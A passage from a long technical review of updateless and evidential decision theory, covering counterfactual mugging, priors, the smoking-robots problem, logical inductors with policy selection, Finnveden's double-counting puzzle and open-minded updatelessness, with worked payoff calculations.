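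Finnveden asks whether the agent would help a recent copy that has since had one different experience, and separately whether it would help a version of itself that does not exist in the ordinary sense. Finnveden thinks it is reasonable to answer yes to both, and that a selfish agent might sensibly answer no to both. A mixed answer may depend on a confusion about existence or personal identity. But DiGiovanni gives something like a mixed answer, saying that the real world has enough problems without caring about counterfactual ones. Many people who want to help strangers would say the same, and they are not obviously confused.

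Selfish values cause a separate problem because what A wants changes as soon as it learns which copy it is. Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, lists this kind of instability among the problems that work on UDT has exposed. Dai is no longer sure that UDT is on the right track.

### Relying on the prior to be right

The value of paying Omega also depends on what other predictors the agent might have met. A commenter on Nesov's post imagines No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay Omega. Suppose the agent's prior assigns probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting Omega. Paying Omega is then worth (1 − p) × $4,950, and refusing is worth p × $10,000, so the agent should pay only if p is below about 33%. An agent that acts on its prior makes the same calculation even after meeting Omega, because it still counts the worlds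 in which it would have met No-mega.

It is therefore dangerous to act on a prior that gives too much probability to strange possibilities. Suppose the prior gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a world ruled by a god who gives 10 million units of utility to anybody who would avoid apples in a world without gods. An agent that learns it lives in a godless world will still avoid apples unless eating them is worth more than about 10,000 units. One defender of UDT replies that an ordinary Bayesian could also give up apples, if it expected a god to reward it after death, and that both agents simply need reasonable priors. But the updating agent can go back to eating apples if it finds good evidence that there is no such god, whereas the prior-based agent will keep avoiding them because its policy already takes that evidence into account.

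Even a reasonable fixed prior can be expensive. In an example from Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024), Omega returns a week after the first payment and asks for money again based on the same coin toss. The prior probability of heads is still 1/2, so the agent pays again. If Omega came every week for a year, the agent would lose $5,200 on a toss whose result it had known since the first week.

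Martín Soto argued in 2024 that relying on a prior also fails to secure cooperation, in response to the hope that very advanced AI systems would avoid conflict simply by being updateless. Soto uses the game of Chicken, in which two players each want the other to give way, and both do badly if neither does. A player who waits to see what the other does, and gives way to aggression, encourages the other to be aggressive. The first player may do better by committing before learning anything.

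Suppose the payoff is 10 for winning, 0 for giving way, and −50 for each player in a clash. If a player's prior gives a 95% chance that the other will give way to an opponent committed to aggression, committing has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7. If both players have this prior and commit at once, both lose 50. Although each chose well by its prior, either could have avoided the clash by finding out more about the other. But each expected the other to take advantage of a player who waited to find out.

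Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because learning just means reacting to news as its past self would have wanted. Another reader added that if updating is the best policy, an updateless agent can adopt that policy. Soto accepts both points. An agent can use its prior to decide that some later acts will depend on what it learns. But it has to decide which acts before it has the information, and it may decide badly. Agents with different priors will also decide differently, so they may fail to coordinate even if each follows its own best policy.

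Updating doesn't solve the problem either, since others can bully an agent that always responds to their moves. Soto sees a trade-off between the benefits of learning and the benefits of commitment, and thinks any rule for settling it depends on the agent's beliefs. Soto compares acting on a fixed prior to staking everything on one favourable bet. Agents that do this may die out, just as gamblers who bet too much go broke, but agents that keep updating may lose most of their resources to others who exploit them.

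Finnveden raises a further worry about cooperation. An EDT agent may have reason to promote the values of distant agents who reason as it does, because doing so is evidence that they will promote its values. How much it should do for each group depends on how likely the group is to exist and how much the group can offer in return. If the agent judges this using its prior, the choice of prior may determine whose values it promotes, and these may include the values of agents it has since learned do not exist. Two agents with the same values and evidence but different priors could then help different groups.

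### The smoking robots

These drawbacks arise because the prior leaves out what the agent has learned. EDT can also go wrong when the agent has learned nothing beyond its prior. Demski (2017), in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, strengthens the problem of the smoker with the harmless habit. The usual defence of EDT relies on the smoker noticing her desire to smoke, so Demski replaces her with robots that cannot observe their own desires.

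A factory makes equal numbers of two types of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10, while the others value it at −1 because cigarettes cost money. Both types value being destroyed at −100. A hunter with a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers destroys all of them, whether or not they smoke. Each robot uses its own utilities to calculate what to do, but the part of it that holds beliefs has no access to them, so it can learn its type only from what it does.

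An EDT smoke-lover compares

EU(smoke) = 10 − 100 × P(smoke-lover | smoke)

EU(abstain) = −100 × P(smoke-lover | abstain)

A smoke-lover smokes only if smoking would raise the probability that it is a smoke-lover by less than 0.1. If all the smoke-lovers smoked and no other robots did, smoking would be worth −90 and abstaining 0, so the smoke-lovers would stop. If robots of both types smoked only by accident and equally often, smoking would be worth −40 and abstaining −50, so the smoke-lovers would start again. In equilibrium, if accidents cause 1% of the other robots to smoke, about 1.5% of the smoke-lovers will smoke. About 60% of smokers are then smoke-lovers, compared with about 50% of abstainers, so a smoke-lover has no preference between smoking and abstaining.

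The hunter ignores what the smoke-lovers do, so abstaining saves none of them and leaves each of them worse off by 10. A CDT smoke-lover smokes. Acting on the prior doesn't help an EDT smoke-lover, because it has received no evidence about its type and so has no earlier beliefs to go back to. The same is true of the woman who takes $1 because she thinks taking $100 would be a sign of a cosmic ray.

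A commenter on Demski's post thinks the robots calculate incorrectly. The smoke-lover allows that it might be another type of robot but still uses a smoke-lover's utilities, so its utilities reflect information that its probabilities leave out. If the robots instead used each type's own utilities, both types would do the same calculation and make the same choice, so smoking would be no evidence of a robot's type. Smoking would be worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and abstaining 0.5 × (−100) = −50, so every robot would smoke, including the ones that dislike it.

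The same commenter changes the payoffs to create a case where CDT does badly. None of the robots now minds being destroyed. Smoking is worth 10 to a smoke-lover that the hunter is about to destroy but −90 to one that survives, because the survivor later falls ill. Any other robot values smoking at −100 and never smokes. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that if it smokes, it must be a smoke-lover, so the hunter will destroy it and it will gain 10. A CDT smoke-lover gives itself an even chance of being either type, values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, and abstains, although smoking would have been better. Another reader defends the CDT robot, arguing that it has no legitimate way to know which type it is.

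Demski concedes that these robots are badly designed, but thinks they are a fair model of one way people are ignorant of their own values. Demski had no example without this flaw. The case is therefore weaker evidence against prior-based EDT than it first appears, but it still shows that returning to the prior cannot correct every misleading correlation.

### Which moment's beliefs?

An agent's beliefs change over time, so anyone who wants to act on a prior must choose which moment's beliefs to use. DiGiovanni thinks an agent that decides to stop updating should use the beliefs it has when it makes the change. Dai questions this in the comments on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. Suppose someone who is unsure about giving up updating resolves that, if she is ever convinced, she will use today's beliefs as her prior instead of the ones she has by then. Dai sees nothing to stop her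 from keeping this resolution. But when the day comes, she could also reason that she would have made the same resolution at fifteen if she had known about the idea, that it was an accident that she didn't, and that she can correct this now by acting as if she had.

The choice affects which versions of counterfactual mugging she pays in. Suppose Omega tells her about the game only after she has learned the result of the toss, and she has lost each time:

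| Beliefs she acts on | Coin tossed in her childhood | Coin tossed yesterday | Coin to be tossed tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her latest beliefs | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Those she has today | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| Those she had at fifteen | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| Those she had before learning anything | Pays | Pays | Pays |

DiGiovanni replies that she has made no mistake by her present standards, regardless of what a hypothetical younger self would have wanted her to do about yesterday's coin. Another commenter asks whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to have been able to fix their beliefs permanently, and expects our later selves to feel the same way about our present selves.

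Dai replies that people do not run a decision theory with a definite algorithm and utility function. If they did, they could ask what it recommended, and the obvious answer would be "the prior you have at the time". Instead, people are moved by philosophical arguments, and Dai doesn't know which moment those arguments will finally lead them to choose.

### What an EDT agent would turn itself into

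In 2025, Cole Wyeth discussed the problem with a number of updateless decision theorists and found no agreement among them about how early a prior an agent should act on. In the strongest version, the agent acts on a prior from before it existed, since somebody may have studied its design when deciding whether to build it. But that prior would contain nothing about the universe except what pure reasoning could show. Wyeth argues that a prior which captures nothing about reality is just a set of mistaken beliefs, and that an agent which acts on it may never correct them.

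Wyeth's alternative is to start with an ordinary updating EDT agent and let it choose its own policy for the future, using everything it knows at the time. Forum writers call the result "Son of EDT". It should do well in any problem with predictors or copies that the original agent foresaw, because the original would have chosen a policy for that problem. Wyeth expects it to do much worse than UDT only in problems that arise around the time of its creation.

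However, the agent might first modify itself too early. If it can rewrite itself as soon as it is switched on, it will choose its policy when it knows almost nothing, and Son of EDT will then have most of UDT's problems. Wyeth blames the situation more than EDT, since no new agent can safely modify itself unless somebody can undo the changes. In *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* (2025), Wyeth adds that agents that become too updateless too early will not come to dominate, but considers the possibility that one with a good or lucky prior might.

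It is also hard to predict what the agent would become. An agent "tiles" if it would keep its decision procedure when given the chance to change it. EDT does not tile, so Wyeth thinks an EDT agent might modify itself in increasingly obscure ways and end up with a policy that nobody can easily describe. Soto says that in the standard formal setting, only a completely updateless agent is sure to leave itself unchanged. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies the conditions under which several versions of UDT would tile.

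One reader of Wyeth's discussion prefers to treat the ignorant earlier standpoint and the informed present one as two cooperating agents. The present agent decides when to follow the earlier one's advice, and might follow it about Omega but not about apples. This would avoid the worst effects of a bad prior, but the present agent needs a way to tell good advice from bad. If it uses everything it now knows to do this, it is back to acting on its current beliefs.

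Son of EDT does not undo any double counting of evidence the agent already has. Suppose one of Christiano's copies stops updating just after it sees its calculator display "true". Its new prior already includes the reading, so it will still accept odds of up to 9,801 to 1. If it had stopped updating before it looked at the display, its limit would have been 99 to 1.

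## Can an agent act on a prior it has never written down?

Christiano's copy can act on the beliefs it had before it looked at its calculator because it knows that it gave X a probability of 1/2 then. Real reasoners rarely have such a record. At fifteen, a person has no opinion about most of the questions she will face at forty. If somebody had asked her then, her answers would have depended on the wording and on how long she thought. In April 2026, Finnveden presented this as a puzzle for anyone who accepts the case against updating.

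### Finnveden's puzzle

People can produce beliefs on demand, so one could define a person's prior as the answers they would give to every possible question after a minute's thought. Finnveden objects that these answers would contradict one another.

Finnveden's example of double counting with proofs uses two independent statements, Y1 and Y2. Suppose that before anyone proves anything, a person answers three separate questions about them. She gives a probability of 40% to both being true, 50% to exactly one being true, and 25% to neither being true, which adds up to 115%. A bookmaker could sell her three tickets, each paying $1 in one of the three cases, for 40, 50 and 25 cents. She would pay $1.15 and get back exactly $1.

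She also can't use her answers to decide what to do. Suppose she has 100 copies, and everyone who finds a proof can risk $1.50 to win $1 if both statements are true. As before, the copies make $100 if both are true and lose $75 if only one is. Her direct answers give these outcomes probabilities of 40% and 50%, so a policy of accepting is worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.5 × 75 = $2.50. But she also thinks that the statements are independent and that each has an even chance of being true. That makes the probabilities 25% and 50%, and the policy is worth −$12.50. She can't act on her prior until she knows which probabilities belong to it.

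The agent could remove the contradiction by thinking harder. But that would change what she believes about mathematics, and an EDT agent that acts on such changes is vulnerable to Finnveden's Dutch book. She has to reason to form a prior, but is then not supposed to let her reasoning change it. Finnveden does not know how to do both, and has a better sense of what current beliefs recommend than of what a prior would. An elegant solution would be a kind of reasoning that can build or refine a prior without causing double counting. Otherwise, Finnveden thinks we may have to change EDT or abandon the idea of acting on a prior.

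Most of decision theory avoids the puzzle by assuming that the agent has no such limits. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) observe in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that the dominant theories of rational choice assume logical omniscience, meaning that agents can carry out every relevant computation.

### Prices for mathematical statements

The main proposal for building a usable prior relies on logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them as they run. A logical inductor treats each statement as a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the statement's probability.

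The traders in this market are simple programs with limited budgets. At each step, every trader supplies a rule for how many shares it would buy or sell at any given prices, and a theorem prover adds consequences of some axioms to a growing list. The algorithm looks for prices at which the traders together can expect to gain almost nothing. Traders that have predicted well have more money, so they influence later prices more than traders that have predicted badly and run out.

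An algorithm is a logical inductor if no reasonably fast trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the market made the same mistake as the person above. A trader could sell one share in each of the three cases, collect $1.15 and pay out $1. If the market kept making such mistakes, this trader would earn 15 cents each time, so the prices must eventually become consistent. For digits of π that are too hard to compute, another trader could profit by buying "this digit is a 7" whenever it cost much less than 10 cents. The price of such statements therefore settles near 10 cents.

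But these guarantees are about the long run. A trader may still make some profit, and at any finite stage the prices can contradict each other. After a short run, the prices may be sensible for statements that many traders have examined and close to arbitrary for the rest.

An agent that put the latest prices into the EDT formula would make logical updates, with the problems they bring. The forum post *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* lists this as one obstacle. The other is that an agent never observes the results of acts it doesn't take. An agent that can take $5 or $10 might keep taking the $5 because it wrongly believes that taking the $10 would end badly, and so never discover its mistake.

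### Choosing a policy with early prices

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, suggests using one inductor at two different times. Another post, *Predictable Exploration*, had sketched the idea and called it a "hackish" way to avoid logical updates. Let n be the number of steps for which the agent can run the inductor before it must act, and let f(n) be a much smaller number, such as the logarithm of n. If n is a million, f(n) is about 20 with logarithms to base 2. The agent then proceeds as follows:

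1. It runs the inductor for f(n) steps.
2. It lists some policies. Each policy is a program that takes the inductor's later prices as input and returns an act.
3. It uses the early prices to estimate its expected utility conditional on having each policy, and selects the policy with the highest estimate.
4. It runs the inductor up to step n, gives the later prices to the selected policy, and performs the act that comes out.

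The third step is the EDT rule applied to policies:

selected policy = the p that maximises E_early[U | my policy is p]

The early prices serve as the prior, and the agent treats the later prices as observations. It can still use everything it calculates after step f(n), because a policy can make the act depend on the later prices in any way. One policy is to take whichever act looks best by those prices. If the early prices give no sign of copies or predictors, the agent may well select that policy and behave like an ordinary updating agent.

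The agent occasionally adopts a policy at random so that the inductor can learn what each policy leads to, including policies the agent would otherwise never try. An agent that has tried taking the $10 will stop expecting it to end badly. The list of policies must also grow slowly as n increases. If it contained many policies that the inductor had little evidence about early on, the policy with the highest estimate would usually be overrated. With a slowly growing list, a trader has time to profit from this pattern by betting against the top-rated policies, which corrects their prices.

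### A mugging over a digit of π

Counterfactual mugging works as well with a mathematical fact as with a coin. Suppose Omega looks at the trillionth digit of π and, if the digit is even, gives $10,000 to an agent that would have paid $100 if it were odd. The agent may suspect that Omega picked an odd digit on purpose. Soto suggests in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that Omega could reassure the agent by asking it for a random number before explaining the game.

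At step f(n), the inductor cannot compute the digit, so the price of "the digit is even" is about 0.5. At this price, a policy of paying if the digit is odd is worth $4,950, the same as with a fair coin, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. The agent selects the first policy and keeps the inductor running. If the inductor has computed by step n that the digit is odd, the policy takes the new price as its input and returns "pay". An agent that used the new price to compare the two acts directly would refuse, because paying would lose $100 and gain nothing.

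The same procedure would prevent the double counting in Finnveden's example. If the early prices are 0.5 for each statement and 0.25 for both together, a policy of risking $1.50 to win $1 after finding a proof is worth −$12.50. The agent therefore chooses a policy of refusing the bet, and later proving Y1 does not change that policy. In XOR blackmail, a policy of paying makes termites no less likely according to the early prices, so the agent refuses to pay there too.

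All of this depends on the inductor having learned enough by step f(n) to understand the game, but not enough to know its outcome.

### Stopping too early or too late

Let q be the early price of "the digit is even". A policy of paying is worth q × $10,000 − (1 − q) × $100, which is positive if q is above about 1%. The agent's choice therefore depends on when it reads the price. The first price in this table is an invented example of what an inductor might produce before its traders have examined the statement:

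| When the agent selects its policy | Price of "even" | Value of a policy of paying | Selected policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price means anything | 0.005 | −$49.50 | Refuse |
| When the inductor understands the game but not the digit | 0.5 | $4,950 | Pay |
| After the inductor has found that the digit is odd | 0 | −$100 | Refuse |

Demski doesn't prove where the middle row begins and ends. With a more slowly growing f, the agent stays ignorant of more facts, so it pays in muggings over easier digits, but it also takes longer to reach sensible policies. Demski regards this as a real trade-off, because an agent that stays open to easily refuted possibilities must also take crazier ones seriously. Demski calls policy selection "a dirty trick" because it gives no guidance about f.

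In a version of Newcomb's problem, the right moment to select a policy depends on the predictor. The predictor can run the inductor for only g(n) steps, which is fewer than n, so the agent can work out whether the opaque box is full by the time it acts. An agent that acted on this knowledge would take both boxes, and even a weak predictor would learn to expect that and leave the opaque box empty. But if f(n) is small enough compared with g(n), the predictor can work out which policy the agent selects and respond to it. The agent then does best by selecting a policy of taking one box.

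In another of Demski's examples, the agent must choose even earlier. Its creator wants it to plant flowers but gives it an arbitrary utility function, and switches it on only after checking that it will plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. Policy selection leads it to plant them if it chooses its policy before it knows whether it exists. But if its axioms describe the agent itself, or if it has sensory data from the start, there may never have been a time when it didn't know that it exists.

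In the comments, Stuart Armstrong asks whether the agent could look for such problems at the very beginning and decide then what to do about them. Demski replies that the inductor's initial beliefs would be too poor for it to recognise them. Richard Ngo suggests a third level, in which the prices at step f(f(n)) determine how to use those at step f(n). If n is a million, an inductor that had run for about 4 steps would then make the first decision. Soto tried such arrangements and says that extra levels protect the agent against more of the facts it should ignore, but give more power to a very uninformed selector.

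Soto concludes that there is no general solution. An early market is chaotic because it has taken in too little information, and a late market has taken in too much. To get the balance right for every fact, the agent would have to know in advance which information it wanted to use, and it could know this only by luck or by having already thought about everything. Demski would prefer to respect human intuitions about which facts an agent should ignore. An agent that ignores too many may give influence to beings we don't think exist, and one that ignores too few may miss chances to cooperate.

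An agent that selects a policy can't change it later, even if it made the selection at the right moment. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* notes that a clever policy might imitate better ones as it discovers them, but that it would be more convincing if the agent could keep thinking about which policy to use without becoming inconsistent.

Demski also describes a problem that no choice of f would solve. A troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as one of its random experiments, but not if it crosses deliberately. Staying put is worth 5, crossing safely 10, and being blown up 0. Suppose the agent had a proof that crossing is worth 0. It would then cross only as an experiment, and the troll would blow up the bridge, so crossing would be worth 0. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if such a proof exists, crossing is worth 0. By Löb's theorem, a formal system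 that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. The agent therefore proves that crossing is worth 0 and stays put, even though it could have crossed safely. Demski had not checked the argument in detail, and Christiano was not convinced. If it is right, any f that keeps growing will eventually let the inductor find the proof.

### Priors that already contain the answer

Policy selection makes the agent ignorant by stopping the inductor early, but one could instead try withholding the axioms. A universal inductor is a logical inductor that receives no theorems and whose prices form a consistent probability distribution at every step. Conditioning those prices on a set of axioms turns it into a logical inductor for the corresponding branch of mathematics. It might therefore seem a good source of a prior uninformed about mathematics.

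The forum post *Doubts about Updatelessness*, which grew out of a discussion with Demski, explains why this fails. The binary digits of π follow a simple rule. A universal inductor that has run for long enough and seen enough of them will expect the rule to continue, and so give a high probability to the true value of a distant digit. Removing the axioms leaves it uncertain about which mathematical theory it is dealing with, but not about the results of calculations.

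Such an agent can do well in a mugging. In the post's version, Omega gives it $2 if a distant binary digit is 1, provided that it would have paid $1 on seeing a 0. If the digit is 1, the agent is almost certain that it will never see a 0, so it can adopt a policy of paying, which costs it almost nothing, and collect $2. If the digit is 0, it adopts a policy of refusing and loses nothing. Over many digits, half of them 1s, it averages $1 per digit, while an agent that always paid would average 50 cents.

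It is hard to say what a world with different mathematics would be like. This is a difficulty for anyone who objects that Omega is asking what the agent would do in such a world, where it would calculate a different digit. An inductor's traders compute the digits of π in many ways, including familiar formulas, methods nobody has invented yet, random sampling, encrypted calculations, and programs that check themselves for errors. To change one digit consistently, Omega would have to change everything connected with it, and the changes would spread to all of mathematics.

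Omega could alter only the most obvious calculations, but the result would then depend on irrelevant details. Suppose the digit is really 1. In one agent's inductor, most of the influential traders calculate π in ways that Omega overlooks. Omega predicts that this agent would still expect a 1 after the change and would pay, so the agent receives the prize. In another agent's inductor, Omega alters the influential traders, predicts that the agent would expect a 0 and refuse, and pays it nothing. The post concludes that the game is unfair, and that muggings of this kind have more to do with influencing the predictor's calculation than with caring about impossible worlds.

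It also gives an example in which an agent does better by looking at evidence before choosing its policy. Suppose that a first bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and that a second bit matches it 75% of the time. Omega plays the $2 and $1 game with the second bit, and the agent may look at the first bit before choosing its policy. If it doesn't look, paying is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = 50 cents. If it looks and sees a 1, paying is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25. If it sees a 0, paying is worth 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −25 cents, so it refuses. It therefore makes an average of 62.5 cents by looking, compared with 50 cents if it doesn't look.

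This works only if Omega keeps the first bit fixed when it imagines the second coming out differently. The post generalises this into a rule that an agent should first update on everything that stays the same in the predictor's imagined alternative, then choose its policy. This is a better stopping rule than a fixed number of steps, but the agent has to know how the predictor thinks, and another predictor may hold different facts fixed.

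These doubts weaken the case against double counting less, because Finnveden's copies lose money over many pairs of statements in the actual world, and no predictor has to imagine that mathematics is different. A universal inductor that had run for long enough might know from the start which statements were true, and would then have nothing to count twice, but a limited reasoner cannot wait that long.

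### Soto's construction

Finnveden wonders whether some minimum level of coherence would make it reasonable to act on a prior, and suggests looking for an answer in later work by Soto. Soto's CV lists this work as *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*, a 2023 technical report with Demski and Alex Appel. It tries to construct fairly coherent and complete priors from logical inductors run for a finite time, and then use those priors to choose policies. A reader describes its model as an "ecosystem" of participants that together improve a data structure the agent uses to make decisions.

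One of the report's requirements is that the agent should tile. Soto explains this as not needing commitments, meaning that the agent should already act as it would if it could bind itself. Demski and colleagues have since sketched tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. Earlier research on agents that must prove their actions acceptable ran into difficulties with Löb's theorem.

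The construction did not remove the trade-off between learning and ignoring information. According to *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, the work only confirmed how basic the trade-off is, and left what to update on as a "free parameter". An agent cannot avoid the trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use. If that decision depends on everything the agent has learned, the agent has still updated; otherwise, it has gained nothing by learning. Soto also mentions unpublished results by a researcher known as Diffractor, in which prior-based policies are not very hard to compute and do well in the long run. These results assume that the agent will not meet much information it would be better off not learning.

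The reader who describes the model as an ecosystem also proposes keeping the standard for judging policies fixed while the agent searches for better ones, always following the best it has found so far. Ordinary Bayesian updating would be among the candidates, so the reader expects the agent to do at least as well as one that updates. This separates the search for a policy from the prior used to score it. But a limited agent also has to calculate the scores, and its estimates change as it calculates. If it works out a digit of π in the process, its estimate of the value of paying Omega could still fall, unless it is made to score policies as if it did not know the digit.

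A prior taken from a briefly run inductor also protects an agent only against double counting what it learns afterwards. Suppose that within the first f(n) steps, the inductors of half of Finnveden's copies prove Y1 and those of the other half prove Y2. Each copy's prior then already assigns probability 1 to the statement its inductor has proved. If the copies still expect one another to choose alike, each will risk up to $2 to win $1 on both statements being true, as an updating agent would. The copies selected no policy before they found their proofs, so no bookmaker could exploit a change of mind, but their policy would still lose money over many pairs.

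### Estimating what an ideal agent would choose

An agent might be able to act on a prior without constructing one. Clifton is not convinced that ideal agents act on a prior, but suggests what somebody who thinks so could do. On a principle that Clifton calls ideal reflection, an agent should maximise its own expectation of an ideal agent's expected utilities. If the ideal agent acts on a prior, a limited agent can use its current beliefs to estimate what that prior would recommend:

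Value(a) = sum over possible priors i of P(i is the ideal prior) × E_i[U | agents like me who saw O do a]

Suppose that a copy has proved Y1 and can risk $1.50 to win $1 on both statements being true. It is 80% confident that the statements are independent under an ideal prior, which would make a policy of accepting worth −$12.50. It gives a 20% probability to their being correlated under that prior, with a 40% chance that both are true, 40% that neither is, and 20% that only one is. The policy would then be worth 0.4 × $100 − 0.2 × $75 = $25. The copy's estimate is 0.8 × (−$12.50) + 0.2 × $25 = −$5, so it refuses.

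For this, the copy needs only opinions about what a good prior would contain, not a complete prior. It also doesn't have to forget its proof of Y1. The principle also applies to decisions about how to reason further, since the agent can estimate the expected value of different learning policies under the ideal prior.

The result depends on what makes the other agent ideal. If it knows all of mathematics, its prior gives Y1 and Y2 each a probability of 0 or 1. A copy that has proved Y1 knows that the ideal prior gives Y1 probability 1, and thinks there is an even chance that it gives Y2 probability 1 too. By the ideal prior, accepting the bet is worth $100 if Y2 is true and −$75 if Y2 is false, so the copy estimates the bet's value as 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $75 = $12.50. This is the same calculation the updating agent makes, and the copy accepts the bet. The copy can avoid double counting only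 if the ideal agent is ignorant of the right facts, and choosing those facts is as hard as choosing f(n).

Clifton admits that it is very unclear how to form beliefs about an ideal agent's prior, but says the same is true of beliefs about an ideal agent that updates. Estimating the prior, however, also requires the agent to decide which of its own discoveries an ideal reasoner would set aside.

### Leaving the prior until later

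Another participant in the 2026 discussion thinks that an EDT agent should give up both empirical and logical updates, and that not knowing one's prior is a manageable problem. People could cooperate well now and work out the prior later, after long reflection and with superintelligent advisers to consult.

The participant thinks people need only two principles for now: it is generally good if the agents in the prior can pursue their goals, and people should cooperate with distant agents who reason as they do. In practice, this means gaining more options for the future, lying and betraying others less, and showing mercy to the weak, since such behaviour seems likely to correlate with good behaviour elsewhere. People would need explicit calculations only in rare cases like Sleeping Beauty.

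Later, people would have to decide whose values to promote with the resources they controlled. The participant imagines them building a coalition in layers. They would start with cooperative people and AI systems from nearby quantum branches, agree with them on a wider group to trade with, and continue outwards. Eventually they would try to include worlds where mathematics is different, dividing influence in a way that all sides could recognise as fair.

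Finnveden replies that this resembles the simpler strategy of ignoring decision theory, keeping options open and leaving the hard questions to superintelligence, but with a little more cooperation. Finnveden likes the simpler strategy in many ways, but thinks some decisions cannot wait. People may need to know now whether learning certain facts could harm them, which distant agents to cooperate with and how much, and whether to try some unusual ways of aligning AI that depend on decision theory.

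The more basic objection is that the plan doesn't address whether EDT is coherent. Extra time and better advisers would help people reason about their prior, but that reasoning itself seems to lead to the mistakes the prior was meant to prevent.

The participant answers that everybody faces questions like this, since anyone might be in a simulation whose makers have given them false beliefs about logic. The participant also argues that an agent's personal history should not matter in the end. At age five, the participant was not sure whether Austria and Australia were different countries, but does not now expect to trade with worlds where they are the same. An agent could instead use something like the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to possibilities that shorter programs can produce, and find a similar construction for logic.

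Finnveden agrees that personal history would matter little to an agent that gave up only empirical updates, because such agents might all eventually learn much the same mathematics. But an agent that also gave up logical updates would have to follow logical arguments to choose its elegant construction and work out what that construction implies. Acting on what it learned from them could expose it to a Dutch book.

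The participant at first doubted that any bookmaker could manage this. If some historical event had depended on a bet about the billionth digit of π, agents in worlds that differed only in that digit could imagine one another and agree on fair terms. But worlds where 1 + 1 = 3 might be impossible for anyone to imagine, so the coalition would have to exclude them. The participant later withdrew this defence, because some theorems that now seem as likely to be true as false may be so fundamental that no coalition could include worlds where they had the opposite truth value.

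## Can some changes of belief be allowed and others ruled out?

Finnveden's puzzle would be solved if some changes of belief were harmless. An agent could use those changes to build and correct its prior, and keep its other discoveries out of the prior. People have suggested treating two kinds of belief as harmless: ideas about possibilities the agent had never considered, and beliefs it needs to reason about its choices at all.

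### Possibilities the agent had never considered

Macé, Clifton and Kollin made the first suggestion in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023). They distinguish being unsure whether something is true from never having thought of it. For example, somebody playing an unfamiliar board game may not know that a certain rule exists. When she discovers the rule, her awareness grows. Bayesian conditioning doesn't cover this, because it only moves probability among possibilities she has already thought of.

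An agent that acts on its prior could ignore the new possibility, which Macé and colleagues call being closed-minded. But this may leave it without instructions, for instance if the new rule forbids the move it had planned. An open-minded agent does the following whenever its awareness grows:

1. It replaces its prior with the one it now thinks it should have had at the start, if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now.
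2. It follows the best policy according to that prior, choosing among the policies that fit what it has already done.

Let P* be the revised prior. An open-minded EDT agent picks the policy p that maximises

E*[U | my policy is p]

where the expectation uses P*. What the agent has observed does not appear in the condition, although p can make its acts depend on it.

*Open-minded updatelessness* describes a game of Chicken between Alice and somebody who predicts her policy perfectly. The predictor moves first, and either swerves or dares (drives straight on). Alice sees this move and then chooses between the same two options. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare. A normal predictor dares only if Alice would respond by swerving. Alice has thought only of normal predictors, so she plans always to dare and expects to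 get 0.

The predictor dares anyway. Alice now realizes that some predictors might be crazy, meaning that they dare whatever she does. Let c be the probability she now thinks she should have given this at the start. A policy of always daring is worth −10c. A policy of swerving when the predictor dares is worth −1, because both kinds of predictor will dare against it. She should therefore swerve if c is above 1/10. If c is 1/2, for example, always daring is worth −5, so she swerves, whereas a closed-minded Alice dares and crashes.

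If c is 5%, however, an open-minded Alice drives straight on, even though she can work out that she will crash. Over 100 such games, five of them with crazy predictors, she loses 50 in total if she always dares and 100 if she always swerves. An updating Alice considers only the game she is in, where the predictor has already dared, so she swerves whatever c is. An open-minded agent can therefore change its policy when it thinks of crazy predictors, but not when it finds out that it has met one.

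If c is above 1/10, a normal predictor can exploit this by daring to make Alice think of crazy predictors and swerve, so she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues also define a rule that ignores a new possibility whenever taking it into account would let someone exploit the agent this way. An Alice who follows that rule crashes into every crazy predictor. They show that no rule can always be both unexploitable and optimal by the revised prior, and they prefer optimality. A commenter on *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. Macé and colleagues replied that Alice gives up none by the prior she now thinks she should have had.

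### Old possibilities that no longer matter

Thinking of something new doesn't help an agent whose prior gives too much weight to something it had already thought of. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), which also contains the story of Omega's weekly visits, describes an agent whose prior gave it a 50% chance of ending up in a world of lizards. The lizards reward anyone whose policy matches an updating agent's. The agent finds itself on Earth but still refuses to pay Omega if the lizards' reward is large enough. It already knew about the lizards, so its awareness has not grown and its prior stays the same.

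One of the people behind the 2023 proposal commented under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that they had also meant to let an agent revise its prior by reflecting on how to set priors. Demski considers going further, with a condition called eventual learning. At time t, the agent acts on its prior updated on everything it had observed by an earlier time f(t), and f(t) increases without limit. Such an agent eventually stops paying Omega over the same coin and trying to please the lizards. Demski uses the condition mainly to show how easily an agent with a fixed prior can fail to learn, and does not necessarily endorse it.

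Eventual learning only delays double counting. Suppose f(t) is half of t, and one of Christiano's copies sees its calculator display "true" in week 10. Until week 20, it acts on beliefs that don't include the reading, so it accepts odds of up to 99 to 1. After that, the reading is part of its prior, and it accepts odds of up to 9,801 to 1.

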